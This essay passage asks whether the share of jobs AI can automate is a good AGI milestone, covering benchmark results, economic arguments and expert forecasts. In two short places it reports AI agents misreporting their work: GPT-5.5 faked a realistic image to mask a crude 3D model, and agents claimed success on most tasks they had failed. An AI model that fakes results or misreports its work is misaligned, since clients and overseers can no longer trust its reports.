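Recent benchmarks have replaced much of this guesswork by giving AI agents paid work, or something close to it, and checking the results. They test tasks and projects rather than whole jobs. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, is the closest to a real market. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the index's designers collected 240 projects that freelancers had already completed on Upwork, where clients hire them. One project is a 3D model of a ring with a different stone, and another is a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The projects took a person 28.9 hours and cost $632.60 on average, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

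An agent gets the client's brief and the same input files as the freelancer. Three trained evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

When the index came out in 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, all tested by July 2026. With 240 projects, chance could move the last figure by four or five percentage points in either direction. Part of the improvement came from a better harness. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project and over 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would. Fable 5 could spend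 $150 per project, five times the original limit. GPT-6 Astra came out after these tests, so 15.8% is probably too low for the best models of December.

The 15.8% figure also applies only to the projects in the index, not to all remote work. The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and exclude physical work, work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring, and work whose results take a long time to judge. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that they also favour images, video and sound, because evaluators had to be able to see or hear the result. Models are weaker at these than at text. The index therefore omits a good deal of work that is easy for AI, as well as some that is hard.

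Counting money instead of projects could change the result considerably. If an agent could do only the cheaper half of the projects, its automation rate would be 50%, but those projects would account for less than a sixth of the money. Scale Labs reports dollars earned separately for this reason.

The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates were flat or slightly higher on projects that had taken a person longer. Current models can finish some digital art or programming in minutes that would take a person hours, yet cannot do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music. A milestone based on the length of tasks that AI can do works fairly well for programming, but would therefore be a poor guide to this kind of work.

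Results also depend heavily on who judges them. The Center built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models, where it matched the human evaluators' average. But it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the humans accepted 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a realistic picture of a bathroom, which would have impressed a judge who didn't also look at the crude, misshapen 3D model it had actually made.

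OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, looked at the same market outside a test and found that AI-related projects on the site had larger budgets and involved more hours. Clients may be using AI to attempt more ambitious work as well as to avoid paying freelancers, so the automation rate is not a direct measure of lost work.

### Office tasks from 44 occupations

OpenAI's GDPval covers a wider range of work, and AI systems score much higher on it. Brand and Burnham explain that its designers started with the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP and chose 44 occupations in which people do much of the work on a computer. Experts then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a price quotation in Excel. Other experts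 compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the one they prefer, or call it a tie.

GPT-5.2 Pro had the best score in February 2026, winning or tying 74% of the time. Ties should count if the milestone only requires machines to match people, as in Nilsson's test, but not if it requires machines to outperform them, as in OpenAI's charter. Without ties, GPT-5.2 Pro's score falls to 60%, and the score for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting falls from 71% to 50%.

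Newer models are considerably more capable, but not every newer score measures how they compare with people. The company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, in which models compete against each other and receive ratings like those of chess players. These ratings rank the models but don't measure the share of tasks on which they match a professional.

GDPval's 74% is a share of tasks, so the example of the ten occupations applies. If a model had an independent 74% chance of succeeding at each of an occupation's 30 tasks, it would complete all 30 less than once in 8,000 attempts. Real failures cluster, so the model would do better in some occupations and worse in others. The 30 tasks, which were written by experts, also don't cover all of an occupation's work.

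The benchmark tasks are also tidier than office work. The agent gets everything it needs at the start and cannot ask questions, and the requirements don't change halfway through. Brand and Burnham think that even perfect scores on such benchmarks would not mean that AI could take over digital professions from start to finish. They expect workers to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do.

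### Business software and the pass mark

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) includes more of the untidiness. It bases its tasks on patterns of work at Zapier, which sells software for connecting business applications. Each task takes place in a small simulated company with its own customer records, emails and spreadsheets. The agent has to find the right information, follow the company's policies and leave every record correct, without asking anyone for help.

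Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* gives an example. The agent must record a deal that the company has just closed with Meridian Corp and notify the right team. Three customers have similar names. The spreadsheet contains an old exchange rate and a new one, and the agent must convert €120,000 at 1.30 rather than 1.10 and report $156,000. The rules about whom to notify are in an email that the agent isn't told about. A second team should also hear about the deal because Meridian's parent company has an unresolved complaint. The agent passes only if it satisfies all six checks, which test whether the right record changed, the right people got the right message and nobody else did.

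Progress under this strict rule has been fast. The best score was 9.9% in April 2026, according to Mostly Serious' *What AutomationBench Says About AI Work* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% in September. Google reported 56.3% for its Neon model in November, according to AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026). In early December, the best results by business function ranged from 43% in human resources to 68% in both marketing and operations, with customer support at 46%.

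The pass mark has a large effect on these figures. As Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) explains, the company runs the same private set of 657 tasks but gives partial credit, counting the share of objectives that a model completes without breaking any rules. In late November, Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* listed two scores for Gemini 4 Neon, both much higher than the 56.3% that Google reported under Zapier's rule:

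| Rule for scoring Gemini 4 Neon | Score |
|---|---|
| Share of tasks with every check passed (Zapier's rule, reported by Google) | 56.3% |
| Share of objectives completed without breaking a rule | 79.3% |
| Share of objectives completed, whether or not it broke a rule | 94% |

Small differences between the two set-ups may explain some of the gap, but most of it is to be expected from counting whole tasks instead of their parts. If a model meets each of six objectives 94% of the time, and success on one doesn't affect success on the others, it meets all six 69% of the time.

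Which row matters depends on how serious a mistake would be. If a colleague reviews the work anyway, an agent that completes 94% of the objectives could save a lot of time. It is much less useful if nobody knows which 6% are missing. In one analysis, Zapier found that agents usually reported success on tasks they had failed. A Claude Opus model did so in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and a Gemini model in 91%. An employer would then have to check every task, and any comparison with human wages should include the cost of checking.

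### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, also estimates how often agents succeed at work OpenAI's own researchers give them. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Because the tasks came up in real research, these estimates come closer than any of the benchmarks to measuring what AI actually does.

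The average hides large differences between kinds of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring model training but failed at 75% of tasks in writing code for inference (running a finished model). A team that mainly monitored training could therefore hand over most of its work, unlike a team that mainly wrote inference code.

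The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) makes clear that the 46% refers to tasks researchers delegated. People tend to delegate what they expect an agent to manage, so the success rate on all research tasks of that length could be lower. The choice of tasks can also hide progress. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks and the agents complete 46. With a better model, the researchers might delegate 200, including harder ones, and the agents might complete 80. The success rate would fall to 40% even though the agents were doing far more of the work.

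In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Failing at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks a month later is compatible with that definition, because the definition sets no minimum success rate. The definition also covers only part of a researcher's job. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue, and the tasks behind the 46% don't include those decisions.

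## Is the share of jobs automated a sign of general intelligence?

Even if everyone agreed on how to count automated jobs, a high count might not be a sign of general intelligence. Goertzel objected to Altman's 95% figure on the grounds that a system could do the jobs by training on all of them. Other critics object that many different systems could each do a few of the jobs, or that the count depends on many things besides intelligence.

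### One job at a time

Marcus, in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, imagines companies replacing every job separately, each with its own specialised system. He thinks this would be impressive but would leave out the "general" in artificial general intelligence. His argument runs:

1. Developers could automate each job with a system built only for that job.
2. Such a system could not do other jobs or learn new ones.
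3. Machines could therefore do nearly all jobs although none of them had general intelligence.

The number of occupations is no great obstacle to building a separate AI system for each one. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* puts the number of jobs in the US Department of Labor's catalogue at about 1,000. If each system cost $100 million, the total would be $100 billion, a small fraction of what American employers pay in wages every year. But Epoch AI also says the catalogue's tasks are much too broad for tracking the automation of AI research. A single entry can cover hundreds of different activities.

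The best reply to Marcus relies on those hundreds of things. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that workers use judgement and knowledge picked up on the job a hundred times a day, and that their tasks change from day to day. He concludes that a predefined set of skills is not enough to automate even one job. His example, in the Dwarkesh Podcast version of the essay, is recognising macrophages, a type of immune cell, on slides that each laboratory prepares in its own way. He thinks it would not be worthwhile to build a training pipeline for one laboratory's slides and then another for the next small task.

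Suppose a pipeline costs $50,000 and saves the laboratory $2,500 of work a year. It would take 20 years to pay for itself, while a new technician could learn the same skill from a colleague in an afternoon. But if 1,000 laboratories prepared their slides in the same way, they could share the pipeline for $50 each. Specialised training is therefore worth the money for common skills but not for local ones. The local skills form a long tail of situations that are each too rare to prepare for but together make up a good part of the job.

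If most jobs have a long tail of unusual cases, Marcus's programme would stall well before 95%, and a system that reached that share would probably be a good general learner. Patel overstates the point when he applies it to every job, because simple control systems replaced elevator operators long ago. Employers can also shorten the tail by changing the work. Laboratories could agree on one way of preparing slides, or send the unusual ones to a few remaining technicians. In the second case, machines would do most of the work without fully automating the job, so the reply is stronger for milestones that count whole jobs than for those that count tasks.

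Developers already do something close to what Marcus describes when they buy practice environments for particular skills, which Patel also criticises. The difference is that they train one model in all of these skills.

In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra discuss how AI might learn to handle unusual cases. Narayanan expects it to learn this, but often only by doing real tasks inside real organisations, which would slow progress. Cotra asks whether AI might instead transfer what it learns in areas where data is easy to collect. On Narayanan's view, the share of jobs automated could eventually become very high through separate training in one kind of workplace after another. If Cotra's suggestion is right, the share could rise in many occupations at once with little training specific to any of them, which would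 be much better evidence of strong generalisation than reaching the same percentage through separate training.

Cheaper training would weaken Patel's reply, since an AI system might one day build the laboratory's pipeline for $50. But a system that could build a good specialist for any new job would be very good at acquiring skills, if the specialists count as part of it. When human engineers build the specialists, most of the generality is in the engineers. Chollet makes the same distinction when he separates what is new to a system from what is new to its developers. To judge what an automated job shows about the AI, we therefore need to know how much people did to prepare the AI for that job.

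### A changing list of jobs

The AI researcher Julian Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, imagines taking a language model into the distant past, along with a computer to run it and a big battery. The model couldn't sow fields, milk cows or build a boat. It could give advice, but a farming economy can support only a few advisers. The thought experiment supports a second argument:

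1. A system does not become more or less intelligent when someone moves it to another time or place.
2. The share of jobs it can do may change enormously.
3. That share is therefore not a measure of its intelligence.

Togelius adds that machines change which jobs exist. Once machines do a kind of work cheaply, it loses much of its economic value, and people find other things to do. Someone 1,000 years ago could hardly have imagined a rheumatologist or a software developer.

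The history of occupations mostly supports him. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) examined what had become of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census by 2010. Many had disappeared, but usually for reasons other than automation. Demand for boarding-house keepers declined, for example, and the telegraph became obsolete. Bessen could attribute only the disappearance of elevator operators largely to automation. A measure that counted only occupations lost in this way would put the automation of those 60 years at 1 in 271, or about 0.4%.

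Automation was extensive in that period, but nearly all of it was partial, and partial automation can increase employment. Bessen gives the example of weaving in the nineteenth century, when machines took over 98% of the labour needed to make a yard of cloth. A yard then took one-fiftieth as much labour, so weaving jobs could increase only if output grew more than fiftyfold. They did increase, because cloth became so cheap that people bought far more of it.

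New kinds of work appeared at the same time. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) compares successive editions of the index that the US Census Bureau uses to classify the job titles people write on their forms. It estimates that roughly 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that the Bureau had added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% in production work. The additions include "airplane designer" in 1950, "technician, wind turbine" in 2010 and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018.

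The 60% is approximate, because the Bureau does not publish how many people hold each title. If six of an occupation's ten titles are new, Autor and colleagues assume that 60% of its workers have new titles, although most workers might hold the four old ones. A 2026 follow-up by the same economists uses workers' own descriptions of their jobs. According to MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, it found that 18% of American workers in 2011–2023 had jobs introduced since 1970. This suggests a slower turnover than the 60% does, but the figures do not contradict each other because they cover different periods.

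A test could answer Togelius's objection by using a fixed list of jobs, for example by asking whether machines can do 95% of the jobs that existed in 2025. The result would still be relative to that year, but Majumdar proved that generality is always relative to some distribution of tasks, so Togelius's objection applies to every measure of breadth. Stating the year addresses the objection about as well as stating the distribution does. However, developers can prepare for a fixed list.

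Another answer is to count the jobs people do after the economy has adjusted. In *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, ParrotRobot defends this approach by pointing out that people today do not say farm machines do half of all work. Another user worried about a world in which AI remote workers cost almost nothing but human manual labour is still valuable. ParrotRobot replied that people in that world would not say they had AGI, because AI could not yet do most of what they did. That may accurately describe how people would talk, but it would also mean that a system that could learn any desk job as well as a person would not count as AGI.

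Togelius thinks it "preposterous" that a technology could be better than people at whatever work they invent in response to it. This was true of tractors, which could not learn the new jobs people moved into. It isn't obviously true of a system that learns as well as people do, because that system could learn the new work too. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a talk published on LessWrong, argues that no economic law requires technology to create jobs, and that it did so in the past because humans were the bottleneck. If machines could quickly learn any new work people found, that would be better evidence of general intelligence than automating any percentage of the jobs of 2025.

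### Wages, law and adoption

Another objection is that employers' decisions depend on more than what machines can do:

1. The share of jobs that machines are doing depends on wages, laws and how quickly organisations adopt new technology.
2. All of these can change while the AI stays the same.
3. A rise or fall in the share therefore need not reflect any change in the AI's intelligence.

Marcus calls the percentage of jobs displaced "a bit of red herring" because it mixes "facts about capital and wages with cognition". For example, an AI bookkeeper that cost $20 an hour to run would replace many workers in a country where bookkeepers earn $40 an hour but none in a country where they earn $10, even though it is the same system.

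Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor take this further in *AGI is not a milestone*, written after OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025. They argue that outperforming humans at most economically valuable work is "a property of the state of the world", not of an AI system. Companies first have to develop useful products, train their staff and reorganise, and governments have to adapt the law. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread. They consider it a category error to test an AI in a laboratory and ask whether it outperforms people at their jobs.

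Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of medical research, where an AI cannot do everything a researcher does unless society allows it to run large experiments on people. They think society should not and will not allow this. But a lack of permission is different from a lack of ability, since a surgeon who loses a licence may still know how to operate. The example is stronger if one considers learning, because a system that nobody allows into hospitals cannot learn from experience there, so over time the ban would also limit its abilities.

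Software development shows how much of a gain can disappear between a single task and a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and managing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. Using a comparison from the same year would have been misleading, because many developers who seemed not to use AI were probably using it privately. The effects of successive tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, added up to these totals:

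| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (proposals to merge changes) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits therefore rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to weak links, the steps that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. These steps did not speed up nearly as much as writing code did.

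They also estimate how far more code can make up for a lack of human effort at the next step. Economists express this as an elasticity of substitution. A value of zero would mean that extra code is useless without extra human effort, and Demirer and colleagues arrive at 0.25. In a simplified version with one step, where code and human effort have equal weight, this gives:

output = (½ × C^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

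C is the amount of code and H is the human effort spent on reviewing it. Both start at 1, so output also starts at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Once there is plenty of code, almost all the remaining gain must come from more reviewing.

The gains shrank further between release and use. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. Either the extra apps were poor or people had not found them yet. The study did not cover software that companies make for internal use, where the gains might be larger.

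AI progress would therefore look much smaller judged by finished software than by code. Slow organisations are only part of the reason, because reviewing code and working out what users want are cognitive tasks, and people would stop being the bottleneck if they could trust AI with them. Patel dismisses the slow-diffusion explanation as "cope for missing capabilities". Demirer and colleagues expect both better models and wider adoption to affect how far the bottleneck eases, which seems more plausible than either explanation alone.

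The usual reply is to count what machines can do, whether or not anyone uses them for it, as the definitions of HLMI and FAOL do. This removes adoption from the definition but makes the share harder to measure. As Bessen recounts, Frey, Osborne and their colleagues judged in 2013 that existing technology could fully automate 37 of the 70 occupations they considered, including accountants, bank loan officers and couriers. By 2016 it had not fully automated any of them. Bessen suggests that the experts may have been wrong, or that there may have been large economic or technical obstacles. Three years is a short time for employers to adopt new technology, so this record alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

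Narayanan and Kapoor seem too pessimistic in believing that no simulation is messy enough to show whether AI could automate real work, even in theory, and that nobody can know until it is in use everywhere. Employers often find out whether a new worker can do a job by trying them out for a few months. Researchers could do the same with AI in a random sample of workplaces, with temporary legal permission and without regard to cost. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* tried something similar on a small scale, testing leading AI agents on three tasks that people at Epoch AI had actually done. Trials would be harder to arrange in jobs where a mistake could kill someone, but a sample without those jobs would still be more informative than expert opinion.

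### A general system that replaces few workers

The share of jobs automated can also be too low to reflect a system's intelligence:

1. A system could learn new kinds of work as well as people do.
2. It might still replace few workers if it cost more than they do, if the law barred it from their jobs or if it had no body.
3. A low share of jobs automated therefore does not prove that a system lacks general intelligence.

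The share of jobs automated can miss an ability that is too expensive to use, as GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games show. If learning such games were a job, employers would have kept the human testers, who needed more moves but were about 26 times cheaper before bonuses. The lack of a body can also hide a system's abilities, as in Togelius's example of a language model in the farming past. A person paralysed from the neck down could not work as a roofer's helper or a dishwasher, two of the jobs on Nilsson's list, but nobody would take this as a sign of low intelligence.

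An account of AGI hosted on the website of the evaluation group METR likewise treats the effect on jobs as uncertain. In this account, AGI can automate cognitive tasks from legal analysis to drug discovery, but whether mass unemployment follows depends on adoption rates, the speed of progress and regulatory barriers.

Defenders of job-share milestones can reply that these obstacles matter more for some jobs than for others. The lack of robot plumbers is weak evidence about intelligence, because plumbers also need hands. Failure at work that AI could do legally, remotely and affordably is much stronger evidence. Agents failed at most of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects in July, and neither the law nor the lack of a body explains those failures, though the index favours visual work.

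Over time, computing can become cheaper and governments can change laws. Patel imagines billions of human-like intelligences that can copy themselves and merge what they have learned. If one of them learned a job, its copies could fill every vacancy for that job. A low share of jobs automated would be easy to explain in the first year of such a system but very hard to explain after ten, at least in remote work.

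Limiting the milestone to remote work makes the share of jobs automated a better sign of intelligence but a worse guide to automation across the whole economy, because machines could do 95% of remote jobs while most people still worked with their hands.

### The case for economic milestones

The economist Robin Hanson has defended tracking job automation since before the current language models existed. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he recalled waves of excitement about AI in the 1930s, 1960s and 1990s, each based mainly on impressive demonstrations. In the 1960s, people thought a machine that played chess well could surely do anything, because they did not appreciate how varied the world's problems are. A single spectacular success would be less likely to distort data on how automated each job is.

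Benchmarks have a similar weakness, since developers can improve a score without making a system more useful. Narayanan and Kapoor make this criticism, and although they object to OpenAI's definition, they call it "potentially very useful" to people interested in AI's effects. A developer who trained a system on every job would have exploited the milestone in Goertzel's sense, but would also have built a machine workforce. Training on ARC-style puzzles might produce only a high score on ARC. A company can distort economic figures by blaming AI for redundancies it would have made anyway, but the output of a whole economy is much harder to fake than a test result.

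Hanson has also used the measure he recommends. *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019) used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019. The average level did not change significantly. According to *Automation*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, the best predictor of a job's automation was whether the speed of equipment set the pace of work. Changes in automation did not predict changes in pay or employment. However, the experts' standards may have drifted. If people in 2019 took for granted technology that would have seemed highly automated in 1999, they would give the same rating despite a real increase in automation.

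In May 2025, Hanson added a note to Overcoming Bias' *No Recent Automation Revolution* that five more years of data had not changed the results much. Those five years began soon after GPT-2 and ended with models that could write working programs and pass professional exams. The measure correctly showed that the economy had hardly changed, but it gave almost no sign of how much AI had improved. In 2019, Hanson told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which looks far too long after the progress of 2026. Data on job automation can help correct exaggerated claims about AI's effects, but job automation is a slow and insensitive measure of what AI can do.

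Hanson has a deeper reason for doubting that job automation and general intelligence are separate. He told AI Impacts that the key to intelligence is having many tools that are not fully general, just as most of the value of ordinary tools comes from specialised ones. If so, Marcus's thousand specialised systems would be much closer to general intelligence than Marcus thinks. But a mind also has to choose and combine its tools in unfamiliar situations. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a more capable version of o3 that plays superhuman chess by finding and running a chess program. That system would at least choose its own tool, while people would have to choose which of Marcus's systems to use for each job.

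For many purposes it does not matter whether the machines generalise. In *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposes insuring workers against an event such as the labour force participation rate falling from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years, before an agreed date. An investment fund would be split into two assets, one that pays out if the event happens and one that pays out if it does not, and workers would buy the first. If a $100 share of the fund split into assets worth $4 and $96 respectively, the prices would imply a roughly 4% chance of the event.

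Hanson's event is precise enough for a contract, unlike most definitions of AGI, but its statistic has a flaw. The participation rate includes people who are looking for work, so it could stay high if machines took most jobs and people kept searching. The share of people in work would be a better trigger. Neither figure measures intelligence, but workers who lose their jobs need the money whether they were replaced by many narrow programs or one general system.

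Some writers would go further and make the economic meaning the main one. Am I Stronger Yet?'s *Beyond the Turing Test* argues that the key question about AI has changed from whether it can think to whether it can "hold down a job". Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, compares general intelligence to phlogiston, a nonexistent substance that chemists once used to explain fire. 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) sympathises with much of Vallor's argument but replies that the term belongs to economics. An economic milestone would still make sense if Vallor were right, but it would be a milestone for the economy and no longer evidence for or against the ability that Goertzel had in mind.

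### New jobs as a test

Economic milestones can provide evidence of general intelligence if they include jobs that did not exist when a system was trained, because its developers could not have trained it on those jobs. People have to learn new jobs too, and their wages show that learning them is difficult. According to the MIT Stone Center, workers in new kinds of job earn more than similar workers in established ones, and this premium shrinks as more people acquire the expertise. The premium is four times as large for new work that comes from technology as for other new work.

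New jobs, however, have almost no effect on a total such as 95%. If 18% of workers are in jobs introduced since 1970, new jobs have added about 0.4% of the workforce per year. The earlier estimate of 60% since 1940 gives about 0.8%. Even at the higher rate, jobs created in the previous six years would make up less than 5% of the total, so a system could reach 95% while failing at all of them. Evaluators would have to report results for new jobs separately, much as they would have to separate system B's score on new tasks from its average.

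Evaluators would also have to check how new each job is. Autor and colleagues note that the Census Bureau added "sommelier" only in 2010, although people had done the work for decades, so a language model trained before then could still have read a great deal about wine service. Other new titles, such as "solar photovoltaic electrician", describe familiar work with a new speciality. The best jobs to test would come from recent advertisements for work that depends on methods or equipment invented after the model's training ended. Evaluators could give the model and newly hired people the same instruction and compare how much each needed before doing the job well.

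## How the choice of milestone changes an AGI forecast

Anyone who forecasts AGI has to choose an event to put a date on, and the choice can move the date by decades. The best-known example comes from Grace and colleagues' surveys of AI researchers. Some questions were about HLMI, when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others were about FAOL, when every occupation is fully automatable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the combined forecasts from three rounds:

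| Year of survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

Even the latest of these forecasts came long before the results of 2026, so the dates are now mainly useful for comparing the two wordings. In 2023, the 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL were 69 years apart. By comparison, the 50% date for HLMI moved by only 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, even though ChatGPT came out between them. The 10% dates in 2023 were ten years apart, so the wording made much less difference to how soon researchers thought the milestone might come.

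Some of the gap between the forecasts for tasks and jobs is probably a framing effect. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes the two 2016 questions as logically equivalent, yet the median answer was 45 years for tasks and 120 years for jobs. Before giving a date for full automation of labour (FAOL), respondents had to consider several occupations and name one they expected to be among the last to be automated. That may have made them think of the hardest cases, whereas "every task" is abstract. Another explanation is that researchers see an occupation as more than a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues did not claim to know the cause.

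Respondents also forecast later dates when they were given a year and asked for the probability than when they were given a probability and asked for the year.

### The panel of 2026

A more recent survey used a more detailed definition. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, in April and May 2026. For this panel, AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

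- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The standard is how well people did the work in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The panel forecast when more than half of its members would agree that such a system existed, which could be later than when one first existed.

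The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Headlines tend to leave out the assumption, which makes the forecast sound earlier than it is. Someone who held all the experts' median views would give a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, reaching 50% only in about 2057.

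The definition requires a system to succeed in every occupation, so a single one that is hard to automate is enough to delay the milestone. But the system may fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, so it could qualify without being able to do any whole job. It could also qualify by training on every occupation, since the definition does not limit training.

The same experts expected that by 2030, 20 years before they expected AGI, AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours. Superforecasters expected this by 2028. A forecaster who treated long programming tasks as a sign of AGI would therefore give a much earlier date than one who used the panel's definition, even if the two agreed about how AI would develop.

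All these forecast dates may already be too late. The median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could already manage 3.1-hour tasks. The panel also answered before GPT-6 Astra and the autumn's proofs.

### What would count on Metaculus

People often quote a much earlier date from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a question on a public forecasting website. In November 2026 the estimate was 15 April 2030. The question, which Barnett (2020) wrote, requires a single system that can do four things:

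- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the participants can exchange text, images and audio, and the judges ask difficult questions to expose the machine
- assemble a detailed model car, such as a 1:8 scale Ferrari, from instructions written for people, when connected to a suitable robot
- score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects
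- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, on the first attempt

The system must also be unified. For example, it should be able to explain its exam answers or describe its progress on the car. A bundle of separate programs, such as Marcus's thousand specialised systems, would not qualify.

The conditions in Metaculus' strong AGI question do not limit how much the system may practise. A developer could spend a year training a robot to assemble model cars, and good exam scores are no longer a serious obstacle. *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a small prediction market on Manifold, raises the concern that a rigid system that can't create new capabilities for itself might still satisfy the question. The market gave a 76% chance that the question would prove too weak, but so few people traded in it that the number means little.

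Metaculus has a separate question about "weakly general" AI, with an easier Turing test, a test of common sense, the mathematics section of the SAT and the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. Its standards are lower, but it limits practice. The system must have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training, and it must explore all 24 rooms of the game after less than 100 hours of play. In this respect, the weaker question is closer to Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency than the stronger one is. In October 2025, forecasters expected weakly general AI in August 2027 and general AI in October 2033.

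Forecasts can give different dates even when they use the same criteria for AGI. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus criteria but has shown a different expected date, 2036. One reason may be that Manifold's figure is an average, which a few very late dates can make much later. If three people expect AGI in 2029, 2030 and 2060, their median is 2030 but their average is about 2040.

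### A thousand dates or one

None of these definitions specifies how a system must acquire its abilities, but a forecaster has to make an assumption about it. The expected share of jobs that machines can do by a year t is:

share(t) = Σ w(i) × P(T(i) ≤ t)

Here w(i) is the fraction of all jobs in occupation i, T(i) is the date when machines become able to do that occupation, and P is the probability that this happens by t. The relationship between the dates for different occupations is difficult to determine.

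If every occupation needs its own training, each T(i) needs a separate forecast, based on how much data the occupation produces, what it would cost to score attempts by computer and to train the system, and how much the work is worth. These criteria would put programming early and running a company late. With 1,000 equally large occupations and enough engineers to prepare systems for 50 a year, machines would reach 95% after 19 years. If developers instead prepared 50 a year for the first two years and then doubled the rate every two years, machines would reach 95% during the seventh year. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how quickly the cost of adding an occupation falls.

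If AI acquires strong generalisation, the dates are linked:

T(i) = G + L(i)

The date when machines can do occupation i can be written as G + L(i), where G is the date when strong generalisation arrives and L(i) is the extra time the occupation needs, perhaps for a robot body or cheaper computing. A milestone that counts the work machines are actually doing would also have to include the time employers take to adopt them. In this model, most of the uncertainty is in G, and many occupations should follow soon after it. A forecaster would therefore pay less attention to individual industries and more to how many examples a model needs to learn an unfamiliar kind of task, or how it scores on a new test format that nobody has prepared for.

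The two approaches can give very different probabilities for a milestone even when they give the same probability for every job. If 100 equally large occupations each have a 50% chance of being automatable by 2035, the expected number of automatable occupations is 50, whether or not the outcomes are independent. If they are independent, the number will almost certainly be between 35 and 65, and the chance of reaching 95 is practically zero. If they all depend on one ability, the number will be either 0 or 100, so the chance of reaching 95 is 50%.

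Real occupations are somewhere in between, because they share methods and computing costs even when each needs its own training. Labour economists often ask experts about one occupation at a time, but this cannot show how closely the occupations are linked. The forecaster also has to ask how much success in automating accounting, for example, would raise the chance of automating teaching.

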